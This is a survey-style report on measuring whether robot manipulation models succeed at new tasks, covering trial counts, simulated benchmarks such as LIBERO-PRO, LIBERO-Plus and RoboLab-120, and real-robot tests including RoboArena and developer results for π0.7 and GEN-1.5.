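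This guidance sets no minimum number of trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* suggests about 100 real trials to measure a single success rate to within 10 percentage points, and *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 per task for conclusions about individual tasks. According to the survey, a team at Toyota Research Institute has a standard of 50 real trials, or 200 simulated ones, for each task and policy. That team's study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), plots the full distribution of plausible success rates. It warns against comparing policies by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap, because they can overlap even when the difference between the policies is statistically significant.

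Comparing two policies usually takes more trials than measuring one. According to *Physical AI*, reliably distinguishing a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% rate takes about 356 trials of each. *Physical AI* also cites an audit of results on the simulated suite LIBERO, which found that many reported improvements were not statistically significant.

Testers can save some of this effort by stopping early, but they need a method designed for it. If they keep adding trials and repeating an ordinary significance test, they will eventually find differences that are not real. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a test called STEP that accounts for repeated checks of the data. It needed only about 20 trials of each policy to tell apart two towel-folding policies with success rates of 56% and 92%. After 100 trials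 of each, it could not tell apart the open models Octo and OpenVLA, which put a carrot on a plate 68% and 76% of the time, not necessarily in that order.

Using progress scores can further reduce the number of trials needed. In the 2026 study, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues compared two policies on a simulated fruit-sorting task. STEP needed 77 trials of each policy using only success and failure, while a new test using partial credit needed 18. The policy that makes more progress may not finish the job more often, so an owner still needs the success rate.

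*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey from November, finds that papers in its field still typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition, without confidence intervals.

Some of the advice is also more useful to researchers than to owners. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends that reviewers value 57 carefully matched trials on one task above 20 unmatched trials on each of five. That makes sense for comparing two policies on that task. An owner with a new request may learn more from the five tasks, because a single task doesn't show how much success varies between tasks.

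## Results on altered and held-out tasks in simulation

Simulation makes large experiments with new tasks practical because a program can move the camera, replace an object or set a different goal. Simulated results can differ from real ones, but they show how much of a high score remains when the test suite changes.

### How LIBERO tests a model

LIBERO has 130 tasks in which a simulated robot arm handles household objects, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Developers usually report results on four groups of ten tasks (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), and some also use a group of 90 called LIBERO-90. They fine-tune a model on demonstrations of the tasks, then test it on the same tasks. Many models now score above 90%, including OpenVLA-OFT, the version of OpenVLA with the revised fine-tuning method.

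Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, set out how little separates the test from the training. They describe a task by its instruction $l$, its visual surroundings $W$, its objects $O$, their starting positions $R_0$ and the rule $G$ that decides whether an attempt succeeded. A LIBERO test task, marked with a prime, typically relates to its training task like this:

$$l' = l \qquad W' = W \qquad O' = O \qquad G' = G \qquad R_0' \approx R_0$$

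Only the starting positions differ, and usually by too little for a person to notice. A model that memorised one movement for each scene could therefore get a very high score.

### Moving the objects and changing the goal

Zhou, Xu and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO to find out whether models do this. It can change the colour, texture or size of the objects in a LIBERO task, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the goal, or the surroundings, separately or in combination. The new goals still use objects and actions from the training data.

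OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 were tested with 50 trials per task. Their success rates fell sharply, often to zero, when objects were moved or the goal was changed. With moved objects, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of trials on the Goal group of tasks, while OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding when an object was moved more than 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 when it was moved more than about 0.4.

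The models performed better with new colours, wording and surroundings, though this varied between models and groups of tasks. A memorised movement still works after such changes. For example, it will still pick up a bowl that has changed colour but not position.

### Seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, created 10,030 altered versions of LIBERO tasks. They kept the goals and varied seven other things. Success rates for three of the models, in percent, were:

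| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original LIBERO) | 76.5 | 94.2 | 97.1 |
| Background textures | 34.8 | 81.4 | 93.3 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 85.0 | 88.7 |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0 | 58.8 | 79.5 |
| Image noise, such as blur | 15.2 | 79.0 | 75.8 |
| Layout of the objects | 28.5 | 68.9 | 74.2 |
| Camera position | 0.8 | 13.8 | 56.4 |
| Starting pose of the robot arm | 3.5 | 6.0 | 31.9 |
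| All altered tasks | 15.6 | 53.6 | 69.6 |

OpenVLA-OFT's score fell by only 4 points with new background textures, but by 65 with a different starting pose. Some of the changes were large, though Fei and colleagues call them modest. For instance, they moved the camera up to twice as far away and up to 75 degrees around the scene.

A second camera on the robot's wrist helps when the main camera moves or the light changes, because it travels with the hand and its close-up view of an object stays much the same. Without a wrist camera, a version of OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 10.4% of the tasks with a moved main camera.

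The layout tasks combine two changes that affect models differently. The performance of several models, including π0, dropped little when extra objects appeared on the table. It dropped much more when the target object was in a different position, which agrees with the LIBERO-PRO results.

A move from the laboratory to an owner's kitchen changes many things at once. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with no change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. If the changes did their damage independently, then

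$$\frac{s_{11}}{s_{00}} = \frac{s_{10}}{s_{00}} \times \frac{s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

Multiplying the separate effects of two changes overestimates how often a robot will succeed when both occur. For example, if new lighting left 90% of the successes and a moved camera left 60%, multiplying would predict that 54% remain under both. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each pair, and consistently found fewer successes than this method predicts.

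More varied training reduces some of these weaknesses. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 successful demonstrations in altered scenes and used them to further fine-tune a version of OpenVLA-OFT. Its score rose from 67.9% to 79.5% overall and from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but with a different starting pose it was still only 30.3%.

Newer models score much higher. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0.5 scores 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) describes a world action model that scores 87.8% overall and 96.2% with different starting poses, compared with 6.0% for π0 on the latter. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the objects remain difficult for the new model.

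Small differences between LIBERO-Plus scores mean little, because researchers run the suite in different ways. OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6% in the original study and 71.4% in the comparison where π0.5 scored 84.6%. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) ran only 15% of the tasks, once each. Training also differs, since the version of OpenVLA-OFT that scored 79.5% was trained on altered scenes.

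### Evidence that models memorise scenes

Both teams also gave models instructions that should have changed their behaviour. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object group, and its success fell substantially only on the Long group. When they asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the training task was to pick up the alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the models tended to go for the soup.

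Zhou, Xu and colleagues replaced an instruction with random letters, and the robot still put the salad dressing in the basket. When they removed the bottle, the robot grasped at the space where it usually stood. In another test, a model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on separately, but failed when one instruction combined the two tasks.

When Fei and colleagues blacked out all the cameras, success fell to nearly zero, so the models were using the camera images rather than replaying movements blindly. They had apparently learned to recognise a scene and produce the movement that went with it.

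Training data that always pair a scene with the same task can cause this, because a policy that ignores the instruction then fits the demonstrations equally well:

$$\pi(A_t \mid I_t, \ell_t, q_t) = \pi(A_t \mid I_t, q_t)$$

A synonym makes no difference to a model that is not using the instruction. This may be why new wording did less harm on LIBERO-Plus than most other changes, whereas Gao and colleagues found that VLAs handled new wording poorly on a real robot. But new wording lowered π0's score by 35 points and OpenVLA's by more than 50, so the words clearly affected what those models did, and Fei and colleagues go too far in concluding that almost all models ignore language.

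Memorisation of this kind can lead a robot to make a mistake without visible hesitation. For example, when asked for the tomato sauce, it may smoothly pick up the soup and put it in the basket.

### Tasks withheld from training

A stricter test is to train a model on some tasks and test it on others. *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulation in Cross-task Generalization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced AGNOSTOS, a suite of this kind with 18 training tasks, each with 200 demonstrations, and 23 test tasks. Thirteen of the test tasks share a type of object or movement with the training tasks (level 1), and ten share neither (level 2). Each model attempted each test task 75 times.

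π0 did best among the existing models, with 17.5% overall, 21.7% on level 1 and 12.0% on level 2. OpenVLA scored 13.6%. PerAct, a model trained from scratch on the 18 tasks alone, scored 14.0%, so OpenVLA's much larger training dataset gave it no visible advantage.

Success rates varied widely between the tasks in these averages. π0 succeeded in 97% of trials on a task with a USB stick and 85% on one with a fridge, but in fewer than 10% on 15 of the 23 tasks, including seven at which it never succeeded. The USB task is in level 2, and most of the other models also did well on it. Without it, π0's average on level 2 would be about 2.5%. A label such as "no shared objects or movements" is therefore a poor guide to how hard a particular task will be.

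Zhou, Ye and colleagues also tried a language model as the controller. Their system, X-ICM, gives the model written descriptions of 18 demonstrations from the training tasks, including object coordinates, and prompts it to write the main movements for the new task. The larger version scored 30.1%. The comparison with π0 is unfair, though, because the simulator gave X-ICM the exact position of every object, while π0 had to work out positions from images.

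LIBERO-90-Novel is a smaller test with newer models. *PrimitiveVLA* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models on 84 of the LIBERO-90 tasks and tested them on eight new ones in LIBERO's kitchens and living rooms, such as closing the middle drawer of a cabinet and stacking one black bowl on another. The last column of the table shows the results with the paper's own method.

| Model | LIBERO-90 tasks | New tasks | New tasks with PrimitiveVLA |
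|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 7.4% | 45.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 89.7% | 13.5% | 71.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.8% | 56.0% | 75.5% |

OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 are only 7 points apart on the tasks they trained on, but more than 40 points apart on the new ones. The researchers used only eight new tasks, which they designed themselves, so the averages could easily differ on another set. The gap is still too large to dismiss, and it would have been hard to predict from the scores on the training tasks.

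PrimitiveVLA divides every task into movements such as grasping, pulling and twisting. A vision-language model plans the sequence, other software marks the target object in the camera images, and the VLA receives a generic instruction such as "grasp the object with green mask". Li and colleagues tested the parts separately. For OpenVLA-OFT, the marks and generic instructions alone raised success on the new tasks from 13.5% to 60.0%, while dividing the tasks into movements without them raised it only to 15.0%. Evidently the model could already make most of the necessary movements, and its main difficulty was connecting a new request with the right object.

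A video can also specify the task. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-WAM*, trained a world action model that is shown a video of a person doing the task before attempting it. They fine-tuned it on 43 of the 50 tasks in RoboTwin 2.0 and tested it on the other seven. It succeeded in 47.0% of trials, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier video-based model. The researchers call this zero-shot, but the video is a demonstration, even though it contains no robot commands, and it gives the robot more information than a typed request would.

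### RoboLab-120

The models in the LIBERO and AGNOSTOS experiments had trained in the simulator. NVIDIA researchers designed RoboLab-120, a suite of 120 household pick-and-place tasks, to test models that had not trained in simulation. The original study, *RoboLab*, evaluated five policies fine-tuned on DROID's real robot recordings and not on the suite. It reproduced DROID's robot, camera positions and typical background so that the simulation would look familiar to the policies.

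π0.5 did best of the five, but succeeded in only 28.0% of trials. Vaguer instructions for the same tasks reduced this to 15.3%. It succeeded in 66% of trials on tasks that involved counting, 21% on those that involved spatial relations and 10% on those that depended on knowing how an object is used.

The researchers rated each task's difficulty by adding its number of steps to a score of zero to three for its hardest skill. π0.5 succeeded in about 30% of trials on both the simple and the moderate tasks, and in 13.5% on the complex ones. Its average progress score on the complex tasks was 44%, so it often did part of the task without finishing it.

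In separate tests with two simple tasks, including putting a banana in a bowl, π0.5 succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials under different lighting but in 60% when the wrist camera was out of position. These results resemble those from LIBERO-Plus. The much lower average success rate over all 120 tasks suggests that a model can handle new lighting and still fail at most new requests.

Other developers have since entered their own systems. The leaderboard that NVIDIA published had these results in early December 2026, among others:

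| System | Type | Uses depth images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Language-model agent | Yes | 86.0% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | Language-model agent | No | 57.1% |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | No | 49.2% |
| Praxis-1 | World action model | No | 46.2% |
| Cosmic | Motion planner with a learned model | Yes | 42.3% |
| VoLo | Agent that uses a VLA | Yes | 28.2% |
| π0.5 | VLA | No | 28.0% |
| π0 | VLA | No | 5.0% |

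AMP1 scores far higher than the best VLA, which scores far higher than π0.5. AMP1 succeeds in 79% of trials on the complex tasks. It attempted each task 25 times, while most other systems made 10 attempts, but this difference has little effect on the precision of the averages because there are 120 tasks.

Differences in training could matter more. NVIDIA chose the five original policies so that none had trained in the simulator, but the leaderboard does not list what the later entrants trained on. The tasks are public, so a developer could tune a system to them. NVIDIA has paused submissions while it revises the process.

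### Language models as controllers

NVIDIA lists AMP1's inputs as colour images, depth images and readings from the robot's joints. A depth image records the distance from the camera to each visible surface, so software can calculate an object's position in three dimensions. A VLA such as π0.5 has to infer the position from colour images. NVIDIA does not give AMP1's size or explain how the model turns a plan into movements.

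Depth images alone cannot explain the 86% score, because Cosmic and VoLo also use them and score 42.3% and 28.2%, while SenseNova-RoboRSI scores 57.1% without them. Being an agent is not enough for a high score either, since VoLo is an agent and does no better than π0.5.

A better-documented system comes from Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs are Native Action Models*, published in October. They connected Qwen-3.8-27B, a general vision-language model with no training on robot movements, to a real robot arm. The control loop has four steps:

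1. Software draws three arrows on the image from the wrist camera to show the model which way the gripper can move and turn.
2. A depth camera measures the distance from the gripper to the nearest surface in front of it, and the model receives this as well.
3. The model reasons about the scene and writes a line of numbers, which gives the direction and distance of the next movement, a rotation, and how far to open the gripper.
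4. Conventional software converts the numbers into joint movements, the robot carries them out, and the cameras take new images.

Without any demonstrations, the system based on a vision-language model succeeded in 79.4% of trials on six simple tasks. It closed a laptop in every trial, put a banana on a plate in 67% of trials and folded a towel in 33%. VLAs needed about 30 demonstrations of each task to do equally well. With 50 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 96.7% of trials, but this fell to 40.2% when the researchers varied the positions, angles and colours of the objects. The vision-language model system's success rate fell only slightly, to 77.3%.

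The method depends on both spatial information and reasoning. Removing either the arrows or the depth measurement reduced success to zero, and turning off the model's "thinking" reduced it to 11.7%.

The system's 79.4% average covers only the six easier tasks on the researchers' list. On the six harder tasks, such as opening a laptop, hanging a cup on a peg and folding a T-shirt, it generally failed without further training. If it had failed every trial on those six, its average over all 12 tasks would have been about 40%.

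These results suggest that a model can learn to handle new requests largely from general vision-language training, provided it also gets usable information about where things are. The PrimitiveVLA experiment fits this explanation, because marking the target object helped much more than practising separate movements. Models may not need much robot data to choose the right object and move it to the right place.

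Robot data may remain important for movements that are hard to describe in numbers. RoboLab-120 consists of tabletop tasks with rigid objects, so AMP1's 86% covers no cloth, cables or bags and little that requires careful control of force. An owner could reasonably expect a language-model agent to be better at putting an unusual object in an unusual place than at folding a shirt.

### Familiar scenes and comparable scores

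*MolmoB0T* (2026), which describes a family of policies trained entirely in simulation, argues that LIBERO and SIMPLER, two popular simulated suites, measure familiarity with particular objects and scenes instead of a general ability to manipulate objects.

They tested this by putting DROID's robot and cameras into both suites and running several policies without fine-tuning. On LIBERO's Object group, π0.5 succeeded in 1% of trials and MolmoBot-Img, one of their own policies, in 8%. Removing the surrounding objects raised MolmoBot-Img's success rate to 36.6%, though it ranged from 2% for butter to 78% for a chocolate pudding. In SIMPLER, π0.5 never succeeded at any of four tasks. Every policy failed with the instruction "put spoon on towel", but adding "the" before each noun led to some successes.

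The researchers conclude that these scores are weak evidence of real competence, since π0.5 succeeded in 39% of their pick-and-place trials on a real robot. However, the near-zero scores could have other causes. The substitute robot differs from the one each suite was designed for, and a model that cannot recognise butter in unfamiliar packaging has a weakness that would matter in a kitchen.

The criticism also applies to the suite that the researchers prefer. Its simulated houses and objects were not in their policies' training data but came from the same collection. Their best policy averages 64% on this suite, and π0.5 averages 10%. Fine-tuning π0.5 on their simulated data raised its average to 36%, so familiarity with the simulator affects scores there too.

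π0.5 appears in enough of these experiments to show how much a score depends on the test. The rows below refer to different fine-tuned versions of the model and different numbers of trials, so the gaps between them do not measure the effect of any single change.

| Test | Fine-tuned on the suite? | What was new | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (Spatial, Object and Goal) | Yes | Slightly different starting positions | 97.5% |
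| LIBERO-Plus | Yes | Camera, lighting, wording and so on | About 85% |
| LIBERO-90-Novel | Yes, on other tasks | The tasks | 56.0% |
| LIBERO-PRO (Goal group) | Yes | Positions of the objects | 38% |
| RoboLab-120 | No | The whole suite | 28.0% |
| LIBERO (Object group) with DROID's robot | No | The whole suite and its usual robot | 1% |

The tests without fine-tuning come closest to a new request in an unfamiliar home. Even RoboLab-120 may overstate how well π0.5 would do there, because its cameras and background were chosen to match the training data. But a model can also do worse in a simulator than in a real kitchen because the simulated images look artificial.

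## Results on new tasks with real robots

Tests on real robots avoid doubts about artificial images, but someone has to set up and watch every trial, so the experiments are smaller. Developers tend to pick tasks that suit their models, so trials run by outsiders are a useful place to start.

### Improvised tests in a university kitchen

In 2025, after Physical Intelligence released π0 publicly, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of it in a kitchen that was not in its training data. According to GRASP Lab's *Evaluating π0 in the Wild*, they used π0-FAST-DROID, a version fine-tuned on the DROID recordings. Their robot was the same type as the one in those recordings, a single Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper, a side camera and a wrist camera.

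The researchers made up tasks as they went along, moved the objects and cameras, and looked for cases that might defeat the model. They call this a "vibe check", after the way people try out a new chatbot. The robot's average progress score was 42.3%, but it finished far fewer tasks than that figure might suggest:

| Type of task | Progress score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-place | 38.4% | 24% |
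| Pouring | 52.3% | 24% |
| Drawers, doors and lids | 37.8% | 28.5% |
| Folding fabric and paper | 47.0% | 19.4% |
| Coffee machines | 8.0% | not reported |

The group reports the same figures (53.5% progress and 24% success) for two other categories, groceries and interaction with people, so one pair may be a copying error.

The robot usually did something sensible without finishing the task. It made some progress closing the lid of a capsule coffee machine but none inserting a capsule. It made 73% progress when pouring from toys and light containers but only 20% when pouring from real kitchenware, partly because its gripper could not hold a glass teapot firmly.

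Some failures had causes that would recur on every attempt. The robot often took hold of a drawer handle and then froze. This version of π0 had no memory, so it chose each movement from the current images alone. In most training images of a hand on a handle, the hand was not moving, so the most likely next command was to stay still. Physical Intelligence's staff suggested adding randomness to the choice of command. The robot also misjudged heights, and pushed a bottle against the side of a bowl instead of lifting it over the rim. Telling it to lift the bottle higher did not help.

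The researchers stress that they ran the trials out of curiosity and not as a rigorous benchmark. The 42.3% average depends on how they divided their time between tasks, and more trials with the coffee machines would have lowered it. They also considered the results impressive, because until then nobody could download a controller, put it on their own robot and expect it to do even simple things.

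The Pennsylvania figures are now mainly of historical interest. The newer π0.7 addresses the lack of memory by receiving images from the preceding seconds. It also makes espresso, although it trained on that task. Its predecessor, π0.5, succeeded in 39% of the MolmoBot researchers' real pick-and-place trials, but the tasks were different from those in Pennsylvania.

### How much the wording matters

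One of the Pennsylvania tasks was to close the lid of a toy toilet. The robot wandered about and never succeeded when told to "close the toilet", but it succeeded every time when told to "close the white lid of the toilet". GRASP Lab does not say how many trials it ran, but a change from 0% to 100% is unlikely to be due to chance unless there were very few.

The scene and the necessary movements were the same, so the change was purely semantic. An owner who used the success rate for the longer request to predict how the robot would do with the shorter one would have been completely wrong.

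Other requests showed a similar pattern. The robot succeeded in 58% of trials when asked to put a can into "the red tray" and in none when asked to put it into "the tray", though the researchers also varied the trays and positions. When they typed a string of random letters, the robot picked up marker pens, which make up about a sixth of the objects in DROID. A robot may therefore start moving without having understood the request.

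The group recommends short instructions with a verb and a clearly described object. This is useful to an owner, but it also creates a way for testers to overestimate a robot. Suppose that a robot has a true success rate of 50% however the request is worded, and a tester tries five wordings with five trials each. The chance that at least one wording succeeds four or five times is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{6}{32}\right)^5 \approx 0.65$$

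A tester who reported only the best wording would therefore have about a 65% chance of publishing a rate of 80% or more. To avoid this, the tester can choose the wording and then measure its success rate in new trials.

Newer models are better at following instructions with unusual wording. Ai and colleagues gave π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 instructions for moving objects on an office desk. All three did well with ordinary requests such as "pick up the spoon". π0.7 did clearly better than the others with requests such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". It did better still when given images of the desired result from a separate world model.

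The company's engineers also tested whether the models would follow instructions that contradicted their training data, by asking them to put dishes in the rubbish bin and rubbish in the dish bin. π0.7 made much more progress than its predecessors. But in another test, the engineers found that rewording a request can still turn failure into success, so the problem remains.

### RoboArena's blind comparisons

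A single laboratory can try only so many tasks in so many rooms. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, spread the work over seven academic institutions that had the same type of robot as the Pennsylvania group. Each evaluator was free to choose the scene and the task. A comparison went like this:

1. A central server picked two policies at random and did not tell the evaluator which they were.
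2. The evaluator arranged the objects and wrote an instruction.
3. The robot attempted the task with one policy and then with the other, from starting positions that the evaluator matched as closely as possible.
4. The evaluator gave each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the better policy and explained the choice.

The evaluators made 612 comparisons, each between two of seven policies. To check the method, they also ran the other five policies on the same task each time, for 4,284 trials in total. The tasks included uncapping, unplugging and dusting things, as well as the usual picking and placing.

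π0-FAST-DROID, the model from the Pennsylvania kitchen, was the strongest of the seven. Pertsch was also the lead author of the study that introduced π0-FAST, so it helped that the evaluators did not know which policies they were comparing. All seven policies were more reliable at moving objects and at simple opening and closing than at using tools, handling cloth or following instructions with several steps. They coped well with changes of viewpoint, lighting and background.

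Atreya and colleagues ranked the policies by their average progress scores across all 4,284 trials and used this ranking as a reference. A ranking from about 100 of RoboArena's blind comparisons came close to it. A conventional evaluation, with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials of each policy, matched it less well. The test favours RoboArena somewhat, because the reference ranking covers the same tasks and includes the same trials. Still, the result makes sense, since success varies so much between tasks.

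### Why a ranking is not a success probability

An owner could use RoboArena's ranking to choose between models, but not to work out how likely the chosen model is to put a vase on a shelf. The standard way to turn such comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability score $\theta$ and sets the chance that evaluators prefer policy A to policy B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

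The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions, so a high score shows only that a policy is better than the others.

Atreya and colleagues extended the model because some tasks are too easy or too hard to separate two policies. Their version sorts the comparisons into groups of tasks, without being told which tasks are alike:

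$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{t} \nu_t \, q_{A,t}\,(1-q_{B,t}) \qquad q_{A,t} = \sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)$$

Here $\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons in group $t$, $\tau_t$ is the difficulty of that group, and $\psi_{A,t}$ accounts for policy A being unusually good or bad at it. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. In the formula, A wins when it solves the task and B does not.

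The quantity $q_{A,t}$ looks like a success rate, but preferences alone cannot reveal its true level. Within one group of tasks, the ratio of A's wins to B's wins is

$$\frac{q_A(1-q_B)}{(1-q_A)\,q_B}$$

The ratio of A's odds of success to B's is 3 if A solves 90% of the tasks and B solves 75%, and also if A solves 10% and B solves 3.6%. In both cases, A would win three-quarters of the comparisons where only one of them succeeds. But an owner would want to rely on A only in the first case.

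Evaluators also often prefer one policy over the other when both fail. In one comparison, neither policy put a cloth on a screwdriver as requested, but the evaluator preferred the one that moved the cloth closer to the objects. In another, both policies succeeded and the evaluator chose the faster one. In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores.

The recorded trials could be more useful to a robot owner than the ranking. An owner with a similar robot could look up the trials most like the task they want done and see how the policy did.

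### A familiar task on an unfamiliar robot

The other results in this section come from developers, who chose the tasks and ran the trials themselves. They have studied, for example, whether a model can transfer a skill to a robot when its training data has no examples of that robot performing the skill.

Ai and colleagues tested this with shirt folding. Their folding data came mostly from pairs of small, light arms, and none came from the test robot, a pair of long, heavy UR5e industrial arms. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of trials and scored 85.6% on progress when guided by images from the world model. The company does not say how many trials it ran.

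For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators folded shirts by steering the same arms remotely. They averaged 375 hours of practice with the company's robots, but none had folded a shirt with these arms before. Each made three attempts without a warm-up. Their success rate was 80.6% and their progress score was 90.9%. No whole number of successes in 30 attempts gives 80.6%, so the count must be slightly off. For 24 successes in 30, the 95% confidence interval is about 61% to 92%, so the robot could be noticeably better or worse than the operators.

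π0.7 did more than copy the movements in its data. The people who recorded the demonstrations usually approached the cloth with a tilted gripper, while π0.7 held the gripper vertically, which suited the heavier arms better. But each shirt began flat on the table, so the result does not cover taking a crumpled shirt from a laundry basket. Matching someone who is steering an industrial arm for the first time is also much easier than matching someone who folds by hand.

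Transfer was easier when the robots were more alike or the data came from several kinds of robot. After training on data from various other robots, all three of the company's models could set a table on a robot that had no data for that task. Only π0.7 did well at putting shirts into a bag when the data came from a small two-armed robot and the test used one large arm. It used the large arm's longer reach to drop the shirts in, whereas the small robot needed its second arm to hold the bag open.

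Google DeepMind relies more on extra training. Parada calls the transfer of skills between robots "incredibly difficult", and *Gemini Robotics 2*, the company's product page for its July 2026 model, promises that the model can be adapted to any two-armed robot in a few hours. This is still fine-tuning, so an owner would have to wait for it to finish before trying the request.

### New tasks from a typed request

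π0.7 can do some short tasks for which the company collected no robot data. Ai and colleagues had it press the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker, wipe headphones with a cloth and spin a desk fan. They put its success rate at 60% to 80% for unseen tasks and unseen pairings of task and robot, compared with over 90% for many tasks in the training data.

An owner might take 60% to 80% as a starting estimate for a simple new request, but the developers selected the tasks behind that range and again give no number of trials. The range also does not apply to long jobs. Ai and colleagues say that simply asking for an unseen task with many stages would not work, so they coached the robot through the air fryer task.

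The company's tests in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms are closer to ordinary use. The robot had to follow several instructions in a row to tidy objects, use furniture and clean up spills. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6, and Ai and colleagues describe its success rate as high. But they count each instruction separately, so the success rate for whole sequences is probably lower.

The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares seen and unseen tasks more directly. The Chinese company X Square Robot tested its general Wall-OSS-0.5 model, an open VLA, on 12 tasks from the training data and five new ones, with no fine-tuning and ten trials of each task. The average progress score was 50.0% on the seen tasks and 53.6% on the unseen ones.

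New tasks may still be harder, because X Square Robot did not match the two groups of tasks for difficulty and tested only five unseen ones. The model made 82% progress at tightening a rope, 60% at pouring beans and 58% at putting toys into a basket. The average across all five was 53.6%, so the other two must have averaged 34%. The company also acknowledges that the public datasets in its training mixture may include related tasks.

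The type of task affected the model's score much more than whether the task was new. The model scored 100% at sorting blocks by colour but only 10% at folding a towel and 9% at plugging in a charger. It did best where the main difficulty was understanding what should go where, and worst where it had to be precise or handle cloth.

The company also tested versions of the model saved earlier in training. The average score on unseen tasks rose from 24.2% to 53.6% overall, but it fell from 41.0% to 34.8% in the middle of training. The score on the toy basket task reached 72% and then fell to 58%. Luck can strongly affect results from ten trials per task, but an owner cannot assume that an update will improve performance on every task.

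### New tasks from one demonstration

Generalist AI tested GEN-1.5 on ten short tasks, such as opening a zip, twisting the lid off a jar and taking money out of a wallet. Prompted with one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, the model succeeded in 59% of trials on average. Fine-tuning on five minutes of demonstrations, about 50 examples per task, raised this to 83%.

The company chose the tasks and says it did not design the training data around them. It does not report the number of trials. The demonstration can come from a person using a pair of handheld grippers, from the robot itself, or from a simulator, although the model was not trained on simulated data. For some tasks, the robot could also copy a person it had watched through its cameras.

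GEN-1.5 could sometimes change its method when the situation changed. After fine-tuning on demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it swept with a banana instead when given one. When given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. The company searched descriptions of about 1.9 million scenes in the training data and found nothing closely similar. This is a better check than most developers report, but it can miss movements that the descriptions leave out. The company gave no success rates for these examples.

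A 59% success rate after one demonstration can't be compared directly with π0.7's 60% to 80% from a typed request, because the tasks were different and a demonstration shows the robot where to grip and how to move. Generalist AI warns that skills learned from one demonstration break down more easily than those learned through fine-tuning.

### A broad laboratory suite and one factory job

Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks, from serving food with tongs to moving liquid with a pipette. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than that of earlier versions, depending on the task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

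These are relative improvements, so they do not show how reliable the model is. A success rate that doubles could go from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%. Infobae does not report the number of trials. It also does not say which tasks, if any, were missing from the training data, so the suite is evidence of breadth but not of zero-shot performance.

The best-known figure for the model, 96%, comes from the pilot at two Mercedes-Benz plants, where Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid arranged metal brackets on trays. The robot had prepared for this job, although the setting was new. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said the models had improved greatly during a few weeks of additional training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory.

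The robot is much more reliable if the 96% is the success rate for whole trays rather than single brackets. If it is the rate for single brackets and the errors are independent, the robot would fill a tray of ten without a mistake only about 66% of the time. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that closing the remaining 4% gap would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*.

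Demonstrations are weaker evidence than either of these results. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes Apollo 2, running Gemini Robotics 2, putting a watering can in a bin on a low shelf after a single instruction. Coordinating its legs, torso, arms and hands to do this was an achievement, but one successful attempt shows only that the success rate is above zero.

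### Optimistic and sceptical readings

These results can be read as rapid progress. In 2025, π0-FAST-DROID completed about a quarter of the pick-and-place attempts in the Pennsylvania kitchen. A year later, π0.7 succeeded in most trials of new short tasks, and GEN-1.5 could attempt a task after seeing it once. Generalist AI compares its model to GPT-3, a 2020 language model that averaged roughly 45% on a range of language tasks when given one example. The percentages are not comparable, but the analogy explains why the company considers its model's modest 59% the start of something important.

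The comparison between 2025 and 2026 mixes two kinds of test. The Pennsylvania researchers were looking for tasks the model would fail, while the later figures come from companies that chose their own tasks. Some of the gap would probably appear even if both groups had tested the same model. Even training on a task does not guarantee success. In tests by the maker of Wall-OSS-0.5, that model averaged 60.5% progress and π0.5 averaged 43.0% after fine-tuning on about 500 demonstrations of each of 15 tasks.

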